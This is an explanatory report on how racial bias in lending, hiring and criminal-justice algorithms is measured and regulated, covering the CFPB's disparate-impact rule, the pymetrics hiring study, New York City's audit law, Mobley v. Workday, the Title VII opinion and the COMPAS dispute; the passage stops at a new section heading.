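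The bureau also argues that the effects test leads lenders to consider race. A lender afraid of being sued over a racial disparity may adjust its policies to reduce it, which the bureau believes could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Opponents said that the bureau had given no example of a lender doing this, and that applicants do not compete for a fixed supply of loans as they do for college places.

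Many of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and some warned that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The bureau responded that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and so hold back models that might expand access to credit, and that the outcome is in any case "a choice of Congress".

Neutral criteria remain illegal if a lender designs or applies them as proxies to favor or disfavor a group. A lender that adopts a ZIP-code rule to keep out Black applicants therefore still breaks the law. As the bureau reads the credit statute, a lender whose model produces the same denials unintentionally does not violate it, even if an equally accurate model would deny fewer Black applicants. Some lenders asked the bureau to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The bureau declined, saying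 that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

The rule also restricts one direct remedy, special credit programs for groups that would otherwise have trouble borrowing. Lenders could previously define those groups by race. According to the CFPB's web page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex as a criterion for these programs.

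The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, borrowers must rely mainly on state law, and some states have their own disparate-impact rules. New Jersey recently adopted one, and the mortgage industry has asked a federal court to strike it down. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the lenders say the rule pushes them toward race-conscious choices. The bureau makes the same objection to the effects test.

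Two lawsuits challenge the federal rule. Two fair-housing groups and two companies that test lenders' models for bias filed the first in Washington on May 27. American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that the companies, BLDS and SolasAI, expect to lose business once the law no longer requires banks to test their algorithms for accidental bias. The plaintiffs argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to the statute and procedurally defective. They also say it is invalid because of how the bureau's acting director was appointed, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026).

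The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule. Both sides have agreed to seek a decision without a trial, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that their written arguments will continue into January 2027. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Boston on October 29. Rouzer writes that it also challenges the limits on special credit programs and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying, a ban that had stopped lenders from avoiding Black neighborhoods when they advertised or opened branches.

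## Hiring

An employer trying to predict who would do a job well has less to go on than a lender or a court. Lenders record missed payments and police record arrests, but a "good employee" is usually someone a manager hired or rated highly, and an auditor may suspect those judgments of bias. Some jobs produce countable results, such as sales, but these can also reflect bias if a manager decides who gets the best customers.

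Employers also never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose a company tests 100 applicants, hires the 50 with the highest scores, and finds that 35 of them do well. If 35 of the 50 it rejected would also have done well, the test was no better than choosing at random, but the company's records wouldn't show it. Lenders can sometimes buy the repayment records of borrowers they declined who got loans elsewhere, but an employer usually doesn't learn that a rejected applicant did well at another company.

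Auditors of hiring software therefore mostly compare selection rates instead of errors.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual standard for detecting bias in hiring comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines define "adverse impact" as a substantially lower selection rate for one group. Under the four-fifths rule, an auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, and flags any ratio below 0.8. Auditors usually also check whether chance could explain the gap.

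Suppose a screening tool recommends 80 of 200 Black applicants (40 percent) and 220 of 400 white applicants (55 percent). The impact ratio is 40/55, or 0.73, which fails the rule. For the significance test, let *s₁* and *s₂* be the two selection rates, *n₁* and *n₂* the numbers of applicants, and *p* the selection rate for both groups together, here 300/600 or 0.5. Then

*z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)] = 0.15 / √[0.25 × (1/400 + 1/200)] ≈ 3.5*

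A *z* of 1.96 or more counts as significant because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, only 5 percent of the time. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, the impact ratio would still be 0.73, but *z* would fall to 1.1, and the auditor could not rule out chance.

The ratio can be misleading for software that recommends most applicants or very few. If a tool recommends 96 percent of white applicants and 80 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes, although it rejects Black applicants at five times the rate of white applicants. If it recommends 5 percent and 3.9 percent, the ratio is 0.78 and the tool fails, although the gap is about one percentage point.

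Failing the rule does not make a tool illegal. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended in 1991, divides a disparate-impact case into three steps.

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

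Under the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, an employer can validate a hiring test by showing that its scores predict job performance, that it samples the work itself (a typing test for a typist), or that it measures a trait the job requires. The first method requires a measure of performance, which is often a manager's rating and exists only for people who were hired. The second doesn't require performance data, but few AI screening tools sample the work itself.

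### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent study of hiring software in use. It uses records from December 2018 to December 2022 from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The data agreement allowed pymetrics to remove confidential information but not to veto the findings.

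Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. To build a model for a client, pymetrics had at least 50 of the client's employees who held that job play the same games. It then trained the model to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and in the study anyone above 0.5 counted as recommended. For the average position, the model recommended 58.2 percent of applicants. With about 2,400 applications per position, an employer was unlikely to consider applicants who were not recommended.

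The "ground truth" for these models was therefore resemblance to people the employer had hired and chosen as examples. If those employees share a habit unrelated to the work, the model can learn to reward it.

The company aimed to debias every model to prevent racial disparities. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven models and found that all had been constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. The games also contain no names, addresses or colleges, so a name-swap test would have nothing to change.

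When Bommasani and colleagues combined all the applications, the results looked acceptable. The models recommended 58.3 percent of white, 56.8 percent of Hispanic, 53.3 percent of Asian and 52.5 percent of Black applications. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, well above the threshold. Earlier research by pymetrics had reached the same conclusion.

But nobody applies to all 1,746 positions at once, and the federal guidelines assess each job separately. The researchers repeated the analysis for every position with enough applicants of known race, using a minimum of 30. Since some of these hundreds of tests would fail by chance, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the tests by *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the true rates were equal, and finds the largest *k* for which

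*kth smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k / number of tests*

The first *k* results then count as significant. In 100 tests, for example, ten results count if the tenth smallest *p*-value is at most 0.005. The correction is meant to keep false alarms to about 5 percent of the results an auditor flags.

| Group | Eligible positions | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
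| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions received 25.87 percent of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the first figure as a share of applicants, but the paper gives it as a share of applications.) If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have advanced. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

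Adverse impact against Black applicants was more common in some kinds of work than in others. After correction, it appeared in 16.7 percent of eligible computer and mathematical positions, compared with 3.1 percent of sales positions.

### How pooling hides a gap

Combining results across positions can hide a disparity when opposite gaps cancel out. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the average looks fair.

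In the other, every gap is in the same direction, but the groups apply to different jobs. The next table shows an invented vendor with two positions.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective position | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 960 of 3,000 (32%) | 0.75 |
| Less selective position | 1,800 of 3,000 (60%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 0.75 |
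| Both together | 2,040 of 4,000 (51%) | 1,760 of 4,000 (44%) | 1.16 |

The vendor fails the four-fifths rule for both positions, but its overall figures seem to favor Black applicants because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get.

A vendor's average quality doesn't help someone who applied for one of the 82 positions, though the vendor could fairly defend that average by noting that 82 out of 772 is a modest number for such a widely used tool. An employer with a single position in the data is also responsible for that position, whatever happened elsewhere.

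### What the pymetrics data leave out

Only 40.2 percent of applicants reported their race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers did not try to estimate the race of the other applicants, and they could not have used BISG because they did not have applicants' names. They expect that the missing data made them undercount the problem, since they could not test positions where too few applicants reported their race, and could not count affected applicants who did not report theirs. That seems right for the number of people affected, but the impact ratios could be too high or too low if people who withhold their race score differently from people who report it.

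The data are also international. Only 16 percent of applicants listed the United States as their country, more than half listed no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is a US standard, so the 82 positions are not a count of possible violations of US law.

The study's biggest gap is that Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models identified people who would succeed. A model with an impact ratio of 0.7 might be measuring something the job requires, or it might be favoring a quirk of the 50 employees it was trained on. The study can't show which, or whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller racial disparity. It also doesn't show whom the employers hired. It does establish a disparity large enough for a regulator to start asking such questions, and under the guidelines a regulator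 needs no evidence about merit to do so.

In the data, some applicants were rejected for every position they applied to, a harm that no audit of a single employer could reveal. Pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so someone who did badly was judged on the same results by every employer that used pymetrics. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation. If four models had each rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 41.8 percent, only about 3 percent would have been rejected by all four. The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also predicted fewer people rejected for every position than they observed, however many positions people applied to.

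The same comparison on the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to large US companies, where no single vendor did the screening, found that the share of applicants rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. In a simulation of 939 real pymetrics applicants and 495 models, every applicant was acceptable to at least 52 models. Being rejected everywhere therefore did not show that an applicant lacked ability, at least as the models measured it.

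### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring software since 2023. It covers tools that score, classify or recommend candidates and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

1. Have an independent auditor examine the tool no more than a year before its use, and calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.
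2. Publish a summary of the results.
3. Tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance.

For a tool that gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. City guidance doesn't let auditors estimate race from names and addresses, so they have to rely on what applicants choose to report.

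The guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from many employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that its example appears to merge all the employers' data into one calculation. This method would have produced a reassuring ratio of 0.90 for the pymetrics recommendations.

In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These counts don't show how many employers complied, because an employer without a report may not use a covered tool. New York City's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human's conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this test, and outsiders can't check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

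Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. But a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's staff identified 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied on complaints, but applicants who get no notice of a tool have little reason to complain about it, and the department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years.

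### Mobley v. Workday

The main court case over AI hiring tools is against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organizations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and received no offers.

Workday doesn't employ the people it screens, so the first dispute was whether applicants could sue it. In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. It let his disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action for age discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age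 Claim Class Action* (2025).

HR Dive (2026) reports that the plaintiffs suing Workday revised their complaint in March to defend claims under California law and a claim of disability discrimination, alleging that the tools use signs such as gaps in employment. In June the judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). By September, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, the plaintiffs also wanted to sue on behalf of Black applicants as a group.

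On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge, Rita Lin, to reject the proposed classes and break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers configure its tools differently and make their own decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and could not analyze age because the data don't include it.

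Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The comparison is sensible, but it needs rates instead of anecdotes. If a feature cut a group's chance of an interview from 5 percent to 3 percent, nearly everyone would still report rejection or silence from both kinds of employer.

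The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. As of early December 2026, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates against anyone.

### The dispute over intent

Mobley's race claim rests on disparate-impact liability, a legal theory the federal government no longer supports. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to stop relying on it as far as the law allows. The Justice Department quotes the order's claim that such liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes.

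The department went further on June 9, 2026, in an opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) calls the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results "without regard to an employer's likely intent". In its view, Title VII covers only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

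The opinion argues, as the CFPB does about lending, that fear of lawsuits leads employers to consider race, since nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than others. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that discarding the results was discrimination. The opinion concludes that Congress can't pressure employers to discriminate by race, because the Constitution forbids the government to do so itself.

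To save the statute from being unconstitutional, the opinion reinterprets each step of a disparate-impact case.

- Applicants must prove that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- Employers need show only that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
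- Applicants must prove that an alternative would be equally effective, including in its cost. If that is "reasonably debatable", they lose.

The obvious difficulty is *Griggs*, the 1971 case that created disparate-impact liability. The employer lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. According to the opinion, there was at least a serious risk of such intent, because the company had introduced a written test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be historically accurate, but the Supreme Court wrote that "absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" such practices.

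Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson replied to the opinion in *Affirming the Constitutionality of Title VII Disparate Impact Doctrine*. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the opinion misdescribes how the standard works, since Title VII does not require racial proportionality. They also say that the opinion ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions and offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate.

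Kim and Johnson make the stronger argument about the statute. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and required employers to justify practices that cause it, without mentioning intent. Kim and Johnson's argument about evidence is weaker. New Haven did discard its exam, and pymetrics did constrain its models to avoid adverse impact. It is debatable whether pymetrics discriminated by doing so, because the same model assessed every applicant for a position and the games included no questions about race. The Supreme Court could also accept the constitutional argument, since in 2026 it read a similar requirement of likely intent into the Voting Rights Act.

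For now, the opinion binds only the EEOC, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) likewise says that the opinion can't change existing law. Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims in court, although CBS News expects those who complain to the EEOC to find it harder to win. The opinion also doesn't address age discrimination, so it wouldn't directly affect Mobley's age claim even if courts adopted it. States can set their own rules, and Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

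### Looking for intent in software

Software has no motives, so an auditor who must show likely intent has to investigate the people who built, bought and configured it. At a company like pymetrics, that would mean asking who chose the 50 employees and why, what the developers knew about the gaps, and which other models they rejected. The harm may be unintended, as with the patient-care model that predicted cost. The intent may also have belonged to prejudiced managers who have since left, but whose choices the model learned from.

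The opinion still accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intent, and it treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with less unequal results as a sign of pretext. Alternatives are easier to find for software than for a written exam, because a developer can train hundreds of models on the same data and compare them. Suppose two models predict managers' ratings equally well but have impact ratios of 0.70 and 0.85. An employer that saw both results and chose the model with the 0.70 ratio would need to explain why.

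But the comparison is reliable only if the ratings are right. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 Black employees do good work, and their managers recognize only 50 of them. A model that correctly identifies all 60 agrees with the managers about 90 employees, while a model that copies the managers' mistakes agrees about all 100. Because of this label bias, the accurate model looks less effective when judged by the ratings, so under the opinion's standard the employer could keep the model that copies the mistakes.

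Requiring proof of intent also gives employers a reason not to test their hiring tools for bias. The opinion observes that an employer often can't know whether a practice has an adverse impact until it runs a study, and objects that such studies bring race into nearly every employment decision. If an employer finds a racial gap and keeps the tool, a plaintiff may cite its knowledge of the gap as evidence of intent. If it changes the tool to reduce the gap, it may be accused of discriminating against the group the change disadvantages, because the opinion treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination when its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that never tests avoids both risks. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep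 testing their screening tools for unintentional bias.

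## Criminal-justice risk assessment

Courts keep records that most employers lack, including whether a defendant released before trial returned to court and whether police arrested the defendant again. These records don't show whether the defendant committed another crime, which is usually what a judge deciding on release most wants to know.

### What the tools take in and predict

Officials in many US states consult risk-assessment tools when they set bail, pass sentence or consider parole. These tools use facts about a person to assign a score or a category such as "high risk". Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, found state rules that list the facts a tool may use, including age, sex and the number of prior convictions. Private companies supply most of the tools state governments use, and some keep the details secret.

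Most of these tools are simpler than the term "AI" suggests. A hypothetical tool might give 2 points for being under 23 and 1 point for each prior conviction, and flag anyone with 4 or more points, such as a 21-year-old with two convictions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a common pretrial tool, similarly adds up points for nine factors. COMPAS appears to be a weighted sum too, although its maker publishes little about it. The review found only one advanced machine-learning system in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

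Since nobody observes offending directly, developers train and test the tools on re-arrests, new convictions or missed court dates. An arrest requires only suspicion, while a conviction also requires a prosecutor to bring a case and win it. Convictions therefore include fewer innocent people but miss more crimes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust missed court dates more, because the court records them however heavily police patrol a neighborhood. But a missed date is weak evidence that someone is dangerous, and the record doesn't show whether the person fled or just missed the bus.

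In the studies the review covers, six pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, meaning they ranked two people correctly about two times in three. Accuracy was broadly similar across racial groups, but three of 11 studies found it lower for defendants of color. Few studies considered how the outcomes came to be recorded.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS in Broward County in May 2016. The journalists compared thousands of defendants' scores, which run from 1 to 10, with new arrests over the next two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

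| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and re-arrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged but not re-arrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged but re-arrested | 532 | 461 |
| Neither flagged nor re-arrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| **False positive rate** | **45%** | **23%** |
| **False negative rate** | **28%** | **48%** |
| **Precision** | **63%** | **59%** |

ProPublica found that, among defendants whom police did not re-arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants, so the false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants. Among defendants whom police did re-arrest, COMPAS had failed to flag a much larger share of white defendants than Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

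Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied in July. Its researchers found that police later re-arrested 63 percent of the Black defendants whom the tool had flagged and 59 percent of the white defendants, so a high score meant a similar chance of re-arrest for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica added that more Black defendants had high scores partly because more of them had prior arrests, which predict new ones.

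Both sides' calculations were correct. Recorded re-arrest rates differed by race, so by Chouldechova's identity the two sides' criteria could not both be met. They disagreed about which comparison matters, and that cannot be determined from the table.

Matias Barenstein showed in 2019 that ProPublica's data contained a mistake. ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not been re-arrested, but kept those who had. This inflated the re-arrest rate and precision, but hardly affected the error rates that ProPublica had emphasized.

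Neither side could tell how many defendants had committed new crimes, because both relied on arrest records. Researchers need evidence from outside the court files to find out whether errors in those records favored one race, and their findings vary by type of crime.

### Drug offenses

Drug use rarely has a victim who calls the police, so arrests depend heavily on where officers look. Surveys can estimate drug use independently of arrests because they include users whom police haven't caught. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites figures based on a national survey in which Black people made up an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but 29 percent of drug arrests.

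Those two percentages imply that Black users were nearly three times as likely to be arrested as other users. Black people's share of arrests was 2.3 times their share of users (29% versus 12.5%), while everyone else's was 0.8 times theirs (71% versus 87.5%).

People may lie about drug use, and the household survey misses those in jail. But lying could explain the whole difference only if Black users lied far more often than others. If everyone else told the truth, about two thirds of Black users would have had to hide their drug use. A more serious objection is that drug arrests include arrests for selling, and that people who buy or use drugs in the street are more likely to be arrested than people who do so at home. This could explain part of the gap without any prejudice by officers, but arrest would still be a poor measure of drug use.

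Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a 2020 report in which Black and white people used marijuana at about the same rate, but police arrested Black people about twice as often for possessing it. They recommend that developers avoid using any drug arrests when predicting reoffending. The numbers are several years old, but they support that advice.

### Violent crime

Many researchers regard arrests for violent crime as a fairer measure, because victims report these crimes and officers have less discretion over whether to arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with police reports to the FBI from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. The reports describe the offender, including their race, even when police arrest nobody, so the researchers could calculate how often a known crime led to an arrest.

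The analysis includes only incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. The last column of the table shows the result of a regression that adjusted for state, weapon, injuries, the relationship between victim and offender, and other circumstances.

| Crime | Incidents | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested | Who was more likely to be arrested, after adjustment |
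|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% | No clear difference |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% | No clear difference |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% | White offenders |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% | White offenders, very slightly |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% | White offenders, very slightly |

Where police treated Black and white offenders differently, they were usually more likely to arrest the white offender, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. Most of the raw gap in arrest rates comes from geography. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 percent of those by white offenders, so the statewide arrest rate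 was much lower for Black offenders.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations. Police may put less effort into investigating crimes against Black people, who are the victims in most assaults by Black offenders, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Departments may also keep records differently. It is impossible to tell from the data which explanations are right, but any of them would distort a risk score. A tool trained on arrests across Tennessee would underestimate the danger posed by defendants in Memphis, where most recorded offenders are Black. This would help the defendants but leave their potential victims, who are also mostly Black, less protected.

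The regression results are fragile. After adjustment, the odds of arrest for robbery were about 27 percent higher for white offenders than for Black offenders, but the difference for assault was only 3 or 4 percent. Giving more weight to some kinds of incident than to others should barely change the results if the regression equation is right, but it did change them. No single number describes the effect of race on arrest, because the effect varied with the victim's race and the offense. Police were usually more likely to arrest a white offender than a Black one when the victim was white, but when the victim was Black, the difference shrank, and for rape and simple assault it appeared to reverse.

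Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger held the circumstances constant in a different way, by studying crimes that a Black person and a white person committed together. Police were more likely to arrest the Black partner. Fogliato and colleagues describe the difference as slight, while Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite the same study for an estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people. Mixed-race pairs are also an unusual sample. Still, the result suggests that the regressions may omit something important about the crimes.

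### Victim surveys and self-reports

Police data cover only crimes the police know about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. The National Crime Victimization Survey fills part of this gap by asking a sample of US households about crimes against them, reported or not, and about the offenders. If victims say that 40 percent of robbers are Black, and 40 percent of people arrested for robbery are Black, then police are arresting the same share of robbers from each group, on average. Earlier studies found that the two percentages roughly match for the violent crimes the survey covers.

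This seems to conflict with the lower arrest rates for Black offenders in the police data, but both can be true. The chance that a crime leads to an arrest is

*P(arrest) = P(police learn of the crime) × P(arrest | police learn of it)*

If police learn of 50 percent of one group's crimes and make an arrest in 40 percent of those, 20 percent of that group's crimes lead to arrest. If they learn of 40 percent of the other group's crimes and make an arrest in 50 percent of those, the share is also 20 percent, because the higher arrest rate offsets the lower reporting rate. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that reporting rates are generally higher when the victim is Black, which would contribute to such an offset.

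Victim surveys have errors of their own. Victims may misjudge a stranger's race or not disclose violence at home, and the surveys cannot cover murder. A match between national averages can also hide large local differences, such as the one between Memphis and Nashville.

Researchers can also ask people what crimes they have committed. Self-reports can reveal offenses that neither victims nor police recorded, but people may lie or forget. Most of the data come from young people in a few places, and adults elsewhere may behave differently. One study, for example, followed adolescents in Philadelphia and in Maricopa County, Arizona. Research also suggests that a small group of offenders each commit more than 100 crimes a year, with a low chance of arrest for each crime, so arrest counts understate how much more crime they commit than occasional offenders.

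Both kinds of survey can correct a group's average, but they can't show whether a particular defendant in the COMPAS data reoffended. *COMBO and COMMA* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2025) describes software for cases where no accurate measure exists. The software treats the true outcome as hidden and fits separate equations for what causes that outcome and for how often the record is wrong. The paper applies it to pretrial data from Prince William County, Virginia, treating an algorithm's recommendation and a judge's decision as two imperfect signs of whether a defendant would fail to comply. The method depends on the equations being right. If the algorithm and the judge both relied on a distorted arrest history, the software could count the distortion as real risk.

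### Why violent re-arrest is hard to predict

Even if violent arrests were a perfectly fair measure, they are too rare for most predictions to be right. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the share of defendants arrested for a violent felony before trial at 2 to 5 percent in most places. The precision of a flag depends on this base rate, *π*, and on the likelihood ratio, *LR*, which is how many times more often the tool flags future violent offenders than it flags other people:

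*precision = LR × π / (LR × π + 1 − π)*

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 30 would be arrested for violence if released. A tool that flags 60 percent of those 30 and 15 percent of everyone else has a likelihood ratio of 4. It flags 18 of the 30 and about 146 other people, so its precision is 11 percent, and a court would have to detain nine people to prevent one violent crime. The ratio would have to be about 32 for flags to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that existing tools have ratios of 2 to 6.

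Heavy policing can make this worse by distorting the tool's inputs. Suppose that in another group of 1,000, violence is just as common, but police stop and arrest people so often that many nonviolent people have long records. If the tool flags 30 percent of them, its precision falls to 6 percent. Pollanen proves a general version of this result for tools that count risk factors. The proof assumes that heavy policing doesn't also lengthen violent offenders' records. If it did, that would offset some of the loss in precision.

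A developer therefore has to choose between two flawed outcomes. Re-arrest for any offense is common enough to predict, but it includes drug arrests, which are the most distorted by race. Violent re-arrest is less distorted but much rarer, which makes it harder to predict.

### Comparing judges who see similar defendants

Researchers can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but they can estimate it in New York City. Judges there receive cases almost at random, as the British lender's examiners did, so researchers can again compare strict and lenient ones. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull used this comparison to estimate how many defendants of each race would have committed misconduct, such as missing court or being arrested again, if judges had released everyone.

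For example, suppose a strict judge releases 50 of 100 Black defendants, and 8 of them (16 percent) commit misconduct. A more lenient judge releases 75 of a similar 100, and 15 of them (20 percent) commit misconduct. If the misconduct rate keeps rising in a straight line with the share released, 24 would commit misconduct if a judge released all 100.

The last step is a guess about people neither judge released. The lenient judge's records alone show only that the number is between 15 and 40, because nobody knows what the 25 detained defendants would have done. The real study compares many judges and does not have to assume a straight-line relationship. The guess also matters less if the most lenient judges release nearly everyone.

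With that estimate, a researcher can compare defendants who pose the same risk. The next table continues the example with all the city's judges combined.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released, out of 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Misconduct among those released | 12 | 13 |
| Estimated misconduct if all were released | 20 | 24 |
| **Release rate, people who would not commit misconduct** | **85%** (68/80) | **75%** (57/76) |
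| **Release rate, people who would** | **60%** (12/20) | **54%** (13/24) |

The judges release Black defendants less often than white defendants in both bottom rows. Weighted by how common misconduct is, the two gaps average about 9 percentage points, so differences in risk explain only about 1 point of the 10-point gap in release rates. In the real data, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributed about two thirds of the gap between white and Black defendants to unequal release rates among people with the same potential for misconduct.

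Arnold, Dobbie and Hull then applied the method to algorithms in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. This also requires estimating how closely an algorithm's recommendations follow misconduct within each race, which they again did by comparing judges. They report that a machine-learning model trained without data on race recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with identical potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for 77 percent of the overall racial gap in the model's recommendations. A simpler model based on a widely used pretrial tool did about as badly.

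The method largely solves the problem of selective labels if judges are really assigned at random and the extrapolation is sound. It does not correct label bias, because "misconduct" still means what the police and courts recorded. In the example, suppose 4 of the 24 Black defendants counted as risky would be arrested without having done anything wrong. The real number is then 20, the same as for white defendants, so differences in risk explain none of the 10-point gap and the method understates the discrimination. If police instead missed a larger share of crimes by Black defendants than by white defendants, as the Tennessee data suggest they might, the method would exaggerate it.

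### Is the cost of fairness overstated?

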